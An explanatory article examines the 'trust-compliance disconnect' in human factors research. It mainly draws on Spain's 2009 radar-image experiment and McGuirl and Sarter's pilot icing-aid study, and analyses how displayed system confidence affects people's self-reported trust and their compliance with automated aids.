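# The trust-compliance disconnect: following an automated aid's confidence level without trusting each level equally

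## What are trust, compliance and system confidence, and why were they expected to go together?

The trust-compliance disconnect is a finding from human factors psychology, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns automated aids, which give a person advice or a diagnosis but leave the decision to that person. Some aids attach a confidence level, such as "75%", to each piece of advice. People may follow the advice more often when this level is higher, yet their reported trust in the aid may not change with the level in the same way. Randall Spain described the pattern in his 2009 doctoral dissertation at Old Dominion University, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*.

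In one trial of his experiment, a student playing a military inspector sees a simulated radar image for one second. It may contain an enemy soldier or vehicle. Enemies face left, friendly soldiers and vehicles face right, and speckled noise makes both hard to make out. After the image disappears, the detection system displays a message that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25%, and a yellow bar fills a quarter of a gauge. The student clicks yes or no, rates their own confidence in that answer from 1 to 5, and then answers "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?" on the same scale. The screen then shows whether the yes-or-no answer was right, and the student gains or loses a point.

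Over many such trials, people clicked "yes" about as often as the displayed percentage implied, but their trust ratings did not rise in step with that percentage.

How odd this is depends on what one takes "trust" to be, and researchers have used the word for several different things.

### An attitude and two behaviours

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work cites for its definition of trust, compares several earlier definitions. Some researchers define trust as an expectation, for instance that another person will keep a promise. Others define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. A few equate trust with the resulting behaviour, so that to trust a machine is to use it. Lee and See chose among these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes,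 attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Under this definition, an inspector who could walk over and check for tanks would not need to trust the detector, because the uncertainty would be gone.

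Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it. The 1-to-5 question at the end of each trial is one such measure, and Spain called the answer "diagnosis trust."

Researchers can measure behaviour without a questionnaire. Joachim Meyer divided people's responses to warning systems into compliance, which is acting as the system advises when it signals that something is there, and reliance, which is taking no action when the system signals that all is well. If a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by leaving the heat off while it stays dark. Compliance and reliance can change separately. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which false alarms mostly reduced compliance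 and missed events mostly reduced reliance. However, one kind of error can affect both. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), participants watched eight gauges, each with its own aid, and only one aid made mistakes. Its false alarms did more than its misses to lower both compliance with and reliance on the other seven aids.

Spain's aid never gave an all-clear. It indicated on every aided trial that a target could be present, and only the percentage changed. People therefore had nothing to rely on in Meyer's sense, and Spain measured compliance as the share of trials on which they answered "target present". So a person who answered "no" when the aid displayed 25% was counted as not complying, even though "no" was more likely to be correct.

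Meyer's description of compliance and reliance changed between 2001 and 2004. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) describes them as "two dimensions of users' trust in warning systems", while *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) describes them as two forms of response to a warning system. A trust-compliance disconnect is close to a contradiction in terms under the earlier wording, because compliance is part of trust, but the later wording allows for one, so whether it occurs has to be tested.

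### Why trust does not settle what people do

Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", by which they mean the use of automation in general. Some of their reasons are practical. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves.

People's use of automation can also depend on how confident they are in their own ability. In experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, participants could run the pumps and heaters by hand or hand them over to automatic control. According to Spain's account of Lee and Moray (1994), the best predictor of their choice was the difference between their trust in the automatic control and their self-confidence in manual control. Trust alone did not predict it. Suppose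 two operators both rate their trust in the automatic pump at 6 out of 10, but one rates their own skill at 8 and the other at 3. The differences are −2 and +3, so the first should tend to work by hand and the second to leave the pump on automatic. Someone who inferred trust from behaviour would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusts the pump far more.

In the dissertation experiments behind this line of work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), Lee fitted a model that followed trust and self-confidence over time and included each operator's standing bias for or against automation. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Trust alone does not account for this, because the model also depended on self-confidence and bias. Thirty years later, in Patton's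 simulated warehouse, higher trust and lower self-confidence again went with more use of the automation.

The link looks much weaker when self-confidence is left out. Patton collected the published correlations between people's self-reported trust in automation and their dependence on it, which included compliance, reliance and simply switching it on. The weighted average was r = .15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a study with six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024) conclude in their journal article on the same question, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

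A correlation across people measures whether more trusting people also comply more. The disconnect concerns whether one person's trust and compliance move together when the aid's confidence goes from 25% to 75%. A habitual sceptic and an enthusiast might both trust the aid more and comply more at 75%, even if the enthusiast complies no more than the sceptic overall. Patton's review contains some evidence about such changes. In the experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust and dependence both tended to rise and fall with it. Few of those studies reported the numbers needed to measure how closely the two moved together, but the direction was consistent. So there were good grounds to expect trust and compliance to rise together within Spain's experiment too, despite the weak correlations across people.

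### System confidence, and what designers hoped it would do

Reliability in that sense is the share of all the aid's advice that turns out right. System confidence is the level of certainty the aid reports for a single piece of advice. An aid can have unremarkable reliability but very useful confidence reports, and Spain's aid was a rather extreme example.

In every 96 trials, his aid gave advice on 72. It displayed 75%, 50% and 25% on 24 trials each, and these percentages were accurate, with a target present on 18, 12 and 6 of those trials respectively. The aid indicated a possible target on all 72 trials, but only 36 had one, so the message "a target could be present" was by itself no more informative than a coin toss. Using the percentages, a person who answered "yes" at 75% and "no" at 25% would have been right on 36 of those 48 trials without looking at any of the images.

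The idea of attaching such numbers to alarms goes back at least to the likelihood alarm displays of Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), which gave graded signals based on how certain an event was instead of just turning on or off. Spain reports that participants who used the graded display alongside a tracking task performed better and divided their attention better than those with an ordinary two-state alarm.

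The theory of why this should help runs through trust. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can actually do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people lean on the aid when they should not, and too little leads to disuse, where they ignore advice that would have helped. Calibration differs from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an aid's advice is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time depending on the case, and that we can score trust on the same scale. A person whose trust goes 25, 50, 75 has good calibration and good resolution. One whose trust goes 45, 50, 55 is about right on average but hardly distinguishes the cases, so resolution is poor. One whose trust goes 45, 70, 95 tells the cases apart as well as anybody and trusts the aid too much in all of them. (A rating from 1 to 5 does not come in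 the same units as a percentage, which makes calibration harder to judge than resolution in a study like Spain's.)

Lee and See also use the term temporal specificity for trust that follows the automation's capability from moment to moment. Displaying the aid's confidence in each case ought to produce this kind of trust. Users who know only that an aid is 70% accurate overall have to guess which 30% of its advice is wrong, but a confidence level for each case helps them identify the doubtful ones. Designers hoped that people would trust the advice more when it was more likely to be right, follow it in those cases, and rely on their own judgement in the others.

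Researchers expected system confidence, trust and compliance to go together mainly because they thought that displayed confidence affects trust, which in turn affects compliance. Many therefore took a change in compliance as a sign that trust had changed, without asking participants about their trust. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) reasoned this way about pilots and an icing monitor. Spain objected that compliance often but not always goes with trust, and he asked his participants about trust directly. The practice he criticised has continued. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate people's trust and remarked that most studies do not explicitly distinguish trust from reliance.

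### Hits, false alarms and the leaning towards "yes"

Compliance, in the sense of how often someone answers "present", depends on both their ability to tell targets from non-targets and their leaning towards "yes" or "no". Signal detection theory measures the two separately. If a target is there, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If there is none, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are used to calculate both measures. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability, and is zero when the person can't tell targets from non-targets at all. The criterion, written c, measures the leaning, and is negative when the person leans towards "yes" and positive when they lean towards "no".

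$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For example, 31% becomes about −0.5, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about +0.5, and 84% becomes about +1.

An inspector who looks at 100 images with a target and 100 without might score 69 hits and 31 false alarms unaided, which gives a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. If an aid then displays high confidence on every image, the same inspector might score 84 hits and 50 false alarms. The inspector now answers "yes" 134 times instead of 100, so compliance has risen by about a third. The d′ is still about 1, so the inspector is no better at telling which images contain a target, but c has moved to about −0.5 because the inspector is more willing to say "yes".

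Whether leaning towards "yes" helps depends on the base rate, the share of trials on which a target is present. When half the images contain targets, the inspector who leans towards "yes" gives 134 correct answers, compared with 138 for the neutral inspector. When three quarters contain targets, the same hit and false alarm rates give 151 correct answers, compared with 138 for the neutral inspector. If the displayed confidence is accurate, targets are more common on trials with a higher percentage, and a person who wants points should lean further towards "yes" on those trials. The calculation requires the person to believe the percentage, but it doesn't include how much they trust the aid.

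## What did McGuirl and Sarter show in 2006, and did they measure trust?

McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots coped better with ice when a cockpit aid displayed its confidence level. They had modelled the display on an earlier kind of alarm. They concluded that the display had improved the pilots' trust calibration. Spain accepted the finding but objected to the conclusion because it was based on compliance.

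### Alarms with more than two states

An on/off alarm has a single threshold. A low threshold catches nearly every fault but causes many false alarms, and raising it makes false alarms rare but misses more real faults. Either way, a near-certain fault and a borderline reading sound the same to the listener. The likelihood alarm display of Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz avoids this by using different signals for different levels of likelihood.

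Suppose an on/off alarm on a pump sounds 90 times in a year, and 18 of those alarms are real. The operator knows only that one alarm in five is worth the walk, and may start to ignore them all. A graded alarm that responds to the same 90 events might give 20 red warnings, of which 14 are real, and 70 amber cautions, of which 4 are real. The graded alarm detects no additional faults, but the operator can now drop everything for a red warning and finish the job in hand before looking into an amber caution. (The price is that the operator will probably be slow to find the 4 real faults among the cautions.)

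The graded alarm did better when Sorkin and his colleagues tested it, but according to Spain, their participants also had a tracking task that the alarm didn't help with. That second task may matter. Later experiments have had mixed results on whether graded confidence helps, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which found no benefit, suggests that people may depend on graded confidence more when another task leaves them less time to check the advice.

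Trust may not be involved in this at all. An operator who leaves an amber caution for ten minutes may trust the alarm system completely, and may be waiting because they believe amber alarms are seldom real. Spain wrote in 2009 that researchers had not yet explicitly tested how system confidence affects trust.

### Thirty pilots and an icing aid

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied an aid that used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help pilots detect and deal with ice in flight. Spain identifies it as the Smart Icing System, which assessed how much stability and performance the aircraft had lost to ice. Sarter had written about this project with engineers at the University of Illinois in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002).

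Thirty instructor pilots took part, in two groups of 15. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit, for a total of 840. The "fixed" group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Spain gives as 70%. The "updated" group saw the aid's current confidence, which Spain says varied among 89%, 50% and 25%.

Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the updated group saw a line graph of the aid's confidence on the current trial and the previous four. The display therefore combined a confidence level with a short history, and comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the level from that of the history. Price also quotes McGuirl and Sarter's definition of system confidence, "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". By that definition, a reading of 25% means a 25% chance that the aid's advice is right,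 not a 25% chance of ice, so a pilot who sees it should suspect that the advice is wrong.

McGuirl and Sarter wanted the display to help pilots pick out the doubtful advice, which an overall reliability figure can't do. Suppose the aid displayed 89% on 18 of the 28 approaches, 50% on 4 and 25% on 6, and that these percentages were accurate. (This split is invented, but it gives an overall reliability of about 70%.) A pilot who always followed the aid would follow wrong advice about 8.5 times. A pilot who followed it except when it displayed 25% would follow wrong advice about 4 times and turn down good advice once or twice.

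McGuirl and Sarter report that the updated group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than the fixed group. According to Price, the fixed group made twice as many errors on the main task. Spain and Price say that the fixed group was too ready to comply with the aid, and Price adds that this was especially true on high-workload trials.

Pilots in the updated group were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This matters in icing because a wing stall and a tail stall can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who persists with the wrong response can make things worse. Price describes these pilots as less anchored to the aid's initial advice and more willing to reject it after checking the information panel.

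The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. By Price's account, McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not demand extra attention. Price objects that no difference between the groups could appear if everyone missed every failure. She is right, and how much extra attention the display demands remains unknown.

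### The step from compliance to trust

McGuirl and Sarter's abstract gives results for stalls, reversed responses and the pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy, but no trust ratings. Price's longer description of the experiment does not mention any either. Spain says that McGuirl and Sarter assumed compliance indicated trust. Price makes the same kind of inference when she takes the lower number of errors in the updated group to mean that trust was better calibrated.

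The accuracy estimates come closest to a measure of trust. The updated group's estimates were more accurate than the fixed group's, which is a little odd because the fixed group had been told the aid's overall accuracy at the start. Perhaps those pilots relied on how the aid had seemed to perform and discounted what they had been told. But an estimate of accuracy is a belief, and in Lee and See's scheme beliefs help to form trust but are distinct from it. Two pilots might both estimate that the aid is right 70% of the time, and only one might find that good enough to act on near the ground.

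An overall estimate also couldn't show whether trust changed from one approach to the next. A pilot could estimate the average correctly and still trust the aid equally at 25% and at 89%.

So the conclusion about trust has to rest largely on what the pilots did. As Spain presents it, McGuirl and Sarter's claim was that the display improved trust calibration, which in turn made compliance more appropriate and flying safer. Working backwards from the behaviour, the argument runs roughly as follows:

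1. People comply with an aid because they trust it, so a change in compliance reflects a change in trust.
2. Pilots who saw the confidence display complied more appropriately, following good advice and turning down bad advice.
3. Therefore the display brought the pilots' trust closer to the aid's real accuracy.

The second premise looks fairly sound, although the evidence for it is somewhat indirect. Spain writes that pilots matched their compliance to the aid's confidence, but the result he describes is a difference between the two groups, and he gives no compliance rates for the 89%, 50% and 25% confidence levels. The groups could in principle differ because the display made pilots more sceptical at every confidence level.

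The updated group made fewer errors, which is evidence against general scepticism as the explanation. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time and a pilot who rejects wrong advice always does the right thing instead. A pilot who follows every recommendation will be right 70% of the time. One who rejects 30% of the recommendations at random will be right only 58% of the time (49% from following good advice and 9% from rejecting bad advice). General scepticism should therefore have produced more errors, so the updated group must have been selective about which advice they rejected.

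However, the pilots may not have used the confidence level alone to decide when to follow the advice. A pilot who reverses a first response when the aircraft does not recover is reacting partly to the aircraft. Price also points out that the task had no single correct answer, because different combinations of controls could make the aircraft safe. This makes it harder to tell which departures from the advice were mistakes.

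The first premise is the weakest part of the argument. Price herself notes that people may rely on an aid they hardly trust when they are short of time or have too much else to do. Her account of the icing experiment may include an example, since over-compliance in the fixed group was worst when workload was high. Busy pilots may have come to trust the aid more, but it seems at least as likely that they had less time to check its advice and so complied more without any change in trust.

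The display could also have changed the pilots' behaviour without changing their trust in the aid. It gives the odds that the advice is right, and a pilot who accepts those odds has a good reason to follow the advice at 89% and to look for something better at 25%, whatever their attitude towards the aid. McGuirl and Sarter argued for the display because pilots need information about each case to decide whether to follow the aid, and that argument doesn't depend on trust as an intermediate step. Assigning pilots to two groups can show that the display changed what they did, but not whether trust was the reason.

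I think accepting the odds is a kind of trust, but a pilot can trust the percentage and the advice to different degrees. A pilot who sees 25% and rejects the advice trusts the percentage a great deal and the advice very little. If we know only that the pilot rejected the advice, we could report high or low trust depending on which of the two we meant. Spain's later comparison figure includes trust for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots at 25%, 50% and 75%, but that trust is also assumed from how they complied.

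### Defining trust by what people do

One can also defend the inference by defining trust as the aid's influence on a person's decisions. This definition is common. Wischnewski and colleagues accepted behavioural measures of trust alongside self-reports when they selected the 96 publications for their survey. They also concluded that the way researchers measure trust calibration often limits what one can learn about an intervention's effects.

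*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) contains a precise version of this approach, based on signal detection theory. A person judges cases with help from a system that classifies each one. The person's cutoff is the amount of evidence they need before they say "yes". If they keep the same cutoff whatever the system indicates, they are ignoring it, and the paper treats this as having no trust in it. If they use different cutoffs for different indications, the distance between the cutoffs measures their trust, and a distance smaller than the optimal one counts as too little trust.

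We can apply the idea to an aid that displays the probability that a target is present. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best criterion for a person with sensitivity d′ is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where p is the displayed probability, assuming that it is accurate. For an inspector with a d′ of 1, the best criterion is about −1.1 when the aid displays 75% and about +1.1 when it displays 25%, a distance of 2.2. Suppose that the inspector's criteria are actually −0.5 and +0.5. The distance is then only 1, and on this approach the inspector trusts the aid too little.

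That might be true, but an inspector who fully believes the percentages and adjusts too cautiously would have the same two criteria. So would one who thinks poorly of the aid but partly follows its percentages because doing so seems to earn points. The distance between the criteria measures how much the percentages influence the inspector's answers, which is useful to know when designing a display. But calling that influence "trust" has the same drawback as Meyer's 2001 wording, because it rules out a trust-compliance disconnect in advance. To find out whether the attitude changes too, researchers have to ask people about it at each confidence level.

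## What did Spain's 2009 experiment do and find?

Spain asked 80 students to rate their trust after every trial on which the aid gave advice. Each student gave 144 ratings, 48 at each confidence level, which he could compare with their "target present" answers. He predicted that trust and compliance would both rise with the confidence the aid displayed. Compliance rose by similar amounts from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75%, but trust rose mostly between 50% and 75%.

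### One aid under two descriptions

Spain recruited 115 undergraduates at Old Dominion University for extra course credit. He removed nine who had given the same answer, "present" or "absent", on every trial, which left 106. Of these, 80 worked with the aid and 26 formed a control group that searched the images without it.

Half of the aided students read that they would work with "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", an expert system from the country's top military research firm, already in use in the Middle East. The other half read about "CONTRAST DETECTOR", a novice system from a small technical college, with a limited database and "relatively ineffective" algorithms. The two aids differed only in their names and descriptions. Before starting, the students had to answer five questions about their aid correctly, so they presumably understood the description.

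Everyone with an aid also read an explanation of its confidence percentages, which reflected how well an image matched the enemy templates in the aid's database. The instructions described 75% as "considerable evidence" of a target, 50% as "variable evidence" and 25% as "little evidence". The students knew that a higher percentage meant a higher chance of a target. The instructions did not state that exactly a quarter of the images marked 25% would contain one, but the students could learn this from the feedback.

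Each student completed two sessions of 96 trials, which took about an hour in total. The images had moderate noise in one session and severe noise in the other, and the order varied between students. Students started with 100 points and won or lost one with each answer. In a pilot test, people scored about 116 with moderate noise and 106 with severe noise.

The students rated their trust after giving their yes-or-no answer and before finding out whether it was right. The image had already gone, so they could not check the advice against it. Trials without advice did not include the trust question.

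Spain collected the students' ratings of confidence in their own answers but reports no results for them. Those ratings could have been useful, given how much self-confidence mattered in the pasteurisation plant experiments.

### Trust and compliance at each confidence level

The table shows averages for the 80 aided students across both descriptions and both kinds of image. The false alarm rate is the share of target-free images on which they answered "present".

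| Confidence displayed | Trials with a target | Diagnosis trust (1 to 5) | Compliance | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2.49 | .36 | .36 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.57 | .54 | .48 |
| 75% | 75% | 3.07 | .75 | .63 |

Trust rose by 0.08 when the aid's confidence level went from 25% to 50%, and by 0.50 when it went from 50% to 75%, so only about 14% of the total rise came in the first step. Compliance rose by .18 and .21 over the same steps, with about 46% of the rise in the first. Even at 75% confidence, the average trust rating was only just above the middle of the scale.

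Spain tested the two steps in trust separately. Because he was making two comparisons, he halved the usual threshold for statistical significance from .05 to .025. The step from 50% to 75% was significant (F(1,79) = 107.15, p = .001, where F compares the size of a difference with the scatter in people's ratings). The step from 25% to 50% was not significant (F(1,79) = 4.72, which corresponds to a p of about .03), though it would have been at the usual threshold.

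He also reports a significant linear trend in trust (F(1,78) = 122.88) and describes the rise as linear. But this test can't establish that the rise was even, because with three evenly spaced levels it compares only the two ends and ignores the middle. The result would have been the same if trust at 50% had been as low as 2.49 or as high as 3.07. The two separate comparisons show the shape of the rise better.

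System confidence had a large overall effect on compliance (F(2,156) = 194.37, p = .001), again with a significant linear trend (F(1,78) = 242.27). Spain did not test the two steps in compliance separately.

The control group helps to show that the displayed percentages caused the change. The control students had the same proportions of targets but saw no percentages, and they answered "present" about half the time throughout. The aided students should have done roughly the same at 25% if they had ignored the aid and judged by eye, but they answered "present" on 36% of those trials.

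In a questionnaire at the end, many participants said they had relied on the aid only when it displayed 75%, because they thought it was wrong at 50% and 25%. Spain reasoned that people with these trust ratings should have complied at 75% and used their own judgement at the two lower levels. But participants' answers in the task followed the percentage at all three levels, which he called a disconnect between trust and compliance.

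Compliance did not match confidence perfectly. Spain defined optimal compliance as .25, .50 and .75, but students answered "present" too often at 25%, whichever aid and images they had. With the clearer images, the novice group's rate at 25% was .30, and Spain gives the expert group's as .37 in one passage and .41 in another. With the noisier images, the expert group also answered "present" too often at 50% (.64) and 75% (.82). The only shortfall he reports is the novice group's rate of .68 at 75% with the clearer images.

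"Optimal" is a slightly misleading name for this benchmark, because its rates of "yes" answers are those of someone who could see every target. Someone who could see nothing would score best by always answering "yes" at 75% and always "no" at 25%, and these students were closer to that situation. Their average sensitivity was a d′ of 0.29, for which the formula in the previous section gives a best criterion of about −3.8 at 75%, meaning "yes" practically every time. Their actual criterion at 75% averaged −0.54.

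### Expertise, image quality and time

The flattering description raised both trust and compliance. Average diagnosis trust was 2.92 in the expert group and 2.50 in the novice group (F(1,78) = 9.49, p = .003), and compliance was .58 and .52 (F(1,78) = 6.51, p = .013). Spain had expected the description to change how people weighed the different confidence levels, especially when the images were poor. He found no such effect on trust and a small one on compliance. With the noisier images, the expert group answered "present" more often than the novice group at 50% and 75% confidence, but not at 25%.

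The description's effect seems to have partly worn off. On a seven-point questionnaire before the first trial, general trust in the aid averaged 4.82 in the expert group and 3.64 in the novice group. On the questionnaires after each session, the averages were 3.31 and 2.84. Some of the questions had changed, so the size of the fall in trust is uncertain, but the gap between the groups had shrunk from 1.18 to 0.47. The students also estimated how reliable the aid was at identifying targets, averaging 57% in the expert group and 50% in the novice group (p = .06). These estimates were fair if the students took the question to mean how often a target was there when the aid indicated one, which was half the time.

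Trust was lower with the noisier images (2.63, against 2.78 with the clearer ones; F(1,78) = 10.32, p = .002), yet students leaned further towards answering "present" with them (criterion −0.18, against −0.01; F(1,78) = 27.56, p = .001). This apparent second disconnect may have little to do with the aid. When Spain analysed the aided and unaided students together, false alarms were also more common with the noisier images (.54 against .40). People may simply lean towards "present" when they can't make out what is there.

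For the noisier images, the dissertation's main table of averages disagrees with its text, and the text is the better source. The table lists compliance rates of .55, .40 and .58 for 25%, 50% and 75%, which would make compliance lowest at 50%. In the text, the expert group's rates are .41 at 25% and .64 at 50%, and the table has both of these figures one column too far to the right. The first column probably holds the trials without advice. The criterion values for these images appear to be in reverse order. The trust ratings seem to be unaffected, since averaging the table's figures for the two kinds of image gives the same 2.49, 2.57 and 3.07 as the text.

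Spain's analyses of change over time also do not match his description of the procedure. He writes that each student completed two sessions, one with each kind of image, but the analyses compare three sessions, and some of these analyses cover only the clearer images. He may have divided each session of 96 trials into three blocks of 32, with eight trials at each confidence level, but he does not say so. The results are still useful if one reads "session" as an early, middle or late period.

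Trust declined slightly over the three periods (F(1,78) = 5.56, p = .02), and compliance declined more clearly (F(1,78) = 33.40, p = .001). The details come from the clearer images, where the changes depended on the confidence level:

- At 75%, trust went from 3.21 to 3.23 and then fell to 3.02. Compliance followed the same course, from .74 to .75 and then .63.
- At 50%, trust fell from 2.76 to 2.57 and then levelled off, while compliance kept falling.
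- At 25%, trust slid from 2.65 in the first period to 2.47 in the third. Compliance dropped from .36 to .28 between the first and second periods.

At 75%, trust and compliance changed together over time, even though the displayed percentage had affected them differently. The late fall in compliance at 75% moved it further from the aid's confidence, while the fall at 25% moved it closer.

Spain had expected the aid's mistakes to damage trust faster in the expert version, because people would expect more from it. He found no sign of this. The group using the expert version trusted the aid more and complied with it more throughout the experiment.

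### False alarms and accuracy

The aided students' false alarm rate rose from .36 at 25% confidence to .63 at 75%, while the control group's stayed about level. The expert group also had a higher false alarm rate than the novice group (.51 against .45; F(1,78) = 6.11, p = .016). Spain counts the rise as a cost of displaying system confidence, and the expert group's higher rate as a cost of presenting the aid as an expert.

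The students raised fewer false alarms at 75% than at 25%, even though their false-alarm rate was much higher at 75%. In a session of 96 trials, 18 of the images marked 25% contained no target, so a rate of .36 means between six and seven false alarms. Only six of the images marked 75% contained no target, so a rate of .63 means about four. Answering "yes" more readily at 75% also helped the students find more targets, and half the targets on aided trials came at that level.

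The aid did not improve sensitivity overall. Average d′ was 0.29 for the aided students and 0.31 for the control group, a difference well within chance (F(1,104) = 0.16). The effect of system confidence depended on how noisy the images were (F(3,243) = 7.84, p = .001). With the clearer images, d′ fell as confidence rose, from 0.79 at 25% to 0.64 at 50% and 0.45 at 75%. With the noisier images, d′ rose, which Spain takes as evidence that confidence information helps when the task is hard. But the values he lists for the noisier images are all close to zero, between −0.18 and 0.07, so the rise is a weak basis for recommending the display.

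The comparison with the control group may also have been a poor test of the aid. The 0.29 appears to be an average of d′ values calculated separately at each confidence level. On the trials marked 75%, the aid displayed the same thing whether or not a target was there, so it couldn't help anyone tell which of those images contained one. The aid's information was in the differences between levels, which calculating d′ within each level leaves out.

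The share of correct answers does include them. The table's compliance and false alarm rates imply that the aided students were right on about 60% of the trials with advice. A person with the control group's d′ of 0.31 and no bias toward either answer would be right on about 56%. This is a rough reconstruction, and Spain did not test the difference, but it suggests that the aid helped a little.

The aid could have helped much more. The aided students finished with an average of 127 points with the clearer images and 109 with the noisier ones. Someone who ignored the images, went by the aid's percentage alone, and guessed at 50% and on the trials without advice would average 124, so the students would have done better with the noisier images if they had done the same.

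### The smaller study by Spain and Bliss

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a 2009 conference paper by Spain and James Bliss, Spain's doctoral adviser, describes the same task with 41 students. A technical group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society ranked the paper third in the country that summer, according to Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009).

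Compliance again followed the displayed confidence. With the clearer images, the students answered "present" on an average of 8.20 of the 24 trials (34%) at 25% confidence, 12.51 (52%) at 50% and 18.39 (77%) at 75%. Spain and Bliss found significant differences between all the levels, including between 25% and 50%. The dissertation tested the steps between levels separately only for trust, not for compliance.

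The description of the aid mattered only with the noisier images. At 75% confidence, students with the expert aid answered "present" on an average of 20.34 of the 24 trials, and students with the novice aid on 17.82. At 50% the averages were 15.74 and 12.81, and at 25% the difference was not significant. False alarm rates rose with the aid's confidence for both kinds of image, from .26 to .63 with the clearer ones and from .41 to .81 with the noisier ones.

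On trials without advice, the false alarm rate was .36 with the clearer images and .57 with the noisier ones. This supports the suspicion that noisier images made people lean towards "yes" with or without an aid.

It is unclear how much the paper adds as a replication. Its 41 students came from the same university as the dissertation's 115 and did the same task, and Spain and Bliss do not say whether any of them were also among the 115.

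The paper also contains no trust ratings, so it can't confirm the trust half of the disconnect. Spain and Bliss nonetheless conclude that their results support earlier evidence that system confidence can improve trust calibration. They inferred this from the students' answers alone, which is the kind of inference Spain objected to in his dissertation of the same year.

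## Did trust and compliance really come apart?

Spain inferred a disconnect between trust and compliance by comparing the students in his experiment with the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's. As he describes it, the pilots matched their compliance to the aid's confidence, presumably because they trusted it. The students also matched their compliance to the aid's confidence, but they trusted some confidence levels more than others.

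The dissertation has one chart for the pilots and one for the students, each showing trust and compliance at 25%, 50% and 75% confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The students rated their trust, but Spain assumed the pilots' trust from their compliance, so the pilots' chart could not have shown a disconnect whatever they thought of the aid. Only the students' data can therefore support the disconnect. If the pilots had rated their trust, their ratings might have been as uneven as the students'.

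The percentages in the two experiments also meant different things. For McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, 25% was a reason to doubt the advice. For Spain's students, it was a reason to think there was no target, and no particular reason to doubt the aid. Yet Spain describes the pilots as trusting that a problem was likely when confidence was high and unlikely when it was low, as if their percentages had meant the same as his. (The pilots' highest level was also 89%, not the 75% in the chart.)

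### What were the students rating?

In the question "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?", a student could take "diagnosis" to mean the percentage, the message that a target could be present, or the advice's help in choosing an answer. Because the aid's percentages were accurate, one can work out how a well-calibrated student's ratings should change with the confidence level under each interpretation.

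| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the percentage | high | high | high |
| Trust that a target is present | low | middling | high |
| Trust that the advice is useful | high | low | high |
| Students' average rating (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.57 | 3.07 |

**Trust in the percentage** should have been the same at all three levels, because the percentages were equally accurate. The students' ratings varied by level, and Spain judged them by this standard when he called their low trust at 25% inappropriate.

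However, a student who trusted all the percentages equally would still answer "present" more often at 75% than at 25%, because they would believe there were more targets at 75%. If the question meant trust in this sense, compliance should rise with the percentage while trust stays the same, and the ideal student would show a wider disconnect than the real ones did.

**Trust that a target is present** should rise with the percentage, and the students' trust did. The experiment's wording encouraged this interpretation. According to the instructions in Spain's appendix, students won a point for correctly confirming a target or correctly dismissing "a false diagnosis", which here can only mean that the aid had indicated a target when there was none. By that wording, the diagnosis was false on 18 of every 24 trials marked 25%, so a low rating was reasonable. Spain and Bliss used "false" in much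 the same way in their conference paper, where they described the aid as prone to false alarms and noted that it never missed a target.

Research on forecasts also suggests that people judge a percentage by the event it names. Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince compared forecasts such as a 70% chance and a 30% chance that team A will win a game. People judged the higher forecast to be more accurate and its forecaster more trustworthy, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015). The two forecasts are equally bold, since a 30% chance for team A is also a 70% chance for team B. But participants concentrated on the team in the forecast, according to *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a press release on the research. Spain's students may likewise have seen 25% as weak support for a target rather than strong support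 for an empty image. The comparison is limited because the forecasters were people and a contrast between 30% and 70% can't explain what happened at 50%.

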